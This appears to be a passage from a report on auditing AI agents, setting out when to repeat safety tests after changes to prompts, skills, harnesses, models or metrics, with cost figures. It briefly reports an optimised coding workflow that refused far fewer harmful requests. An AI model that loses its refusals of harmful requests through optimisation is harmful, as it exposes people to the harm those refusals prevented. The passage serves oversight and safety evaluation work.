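Current agents seem weakest at evidence and feedback, which includes recording how skills are used and controlling how they change. When Xia and colleagues compared eight systems with their proposed architecture, they rated 15 responsibilities as only partly met or not established, and 14 of these concerned evidence and feedback. An agent may correct a skill for a single run or save the correction for later. Xia and colleagues point out that a saved correction can reach other users, so its review must consider more than the run that prompted it.

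### When to repeat the audit

A rule that required new safety tests only after a change to a model's weights would miss every change described here. GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy on IFBench rose from 42.9% to 66.7% through a new prompt alone. Safety can change as much as capability does, as it did in the optimised coding workflow that refused far fewer harmful requests. A better rule would respond to changes in any part of the system that can affect its behaviour:

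| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A prompt or demonstration | The item-by-item comparison and the separate safety measures |
| A skill or tool | The same tests, and a check of what the installed skills can do together |
| The harness | The same tests, and a check that it still enforces permissions |
| The model | All the tests, including the removal of individual instructions, because the new model may respond to them differently |
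| The metric or its data | A test of the old and new versions with the corrected metric |

Changes that improve an agent with one model can make it worse with another. Ursekar and colleagues optimised agents that used GPT-4.1 mini and then ran the best versions with other models. On customer-service tasks for a shop, optimisation raised the success rate by 24 percentage points with GPT-4.1 and by 22 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a set of research questions, it improved results by seven points with GPT-4.1 but worsened them by six points with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

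The model may also change without any action by the developer. Mitra and Mahmud cite an earlier study of toxicity detection with models that providers host and update, in which 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong across updates. In 87.9% of the cases where overall accuracy improved, some predictions that had been correct became wrong. A developer who records only a general model name may not notice that the provider has replaced the version behind it. Some logs in Mitra and Mahmud's own study contain general names instead of dated versions.

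How often a developer can afford a full audit depends on the task. The whole hearsay experiment, including optimisation and testing, cost less than 40 cents per model, so a developer could repeat the tests after every edit. One pass through the 89 command-line tasks cost about $180. In the second of the three runs on those tasks, the coding agent cost $2.97 and saved 15 commits. Testing each commit on all the tasks would have cost about $2,700. For agents like this, developers will probably have to run a short list of safety tests after every change and run the full audit only on versions they intend to release.
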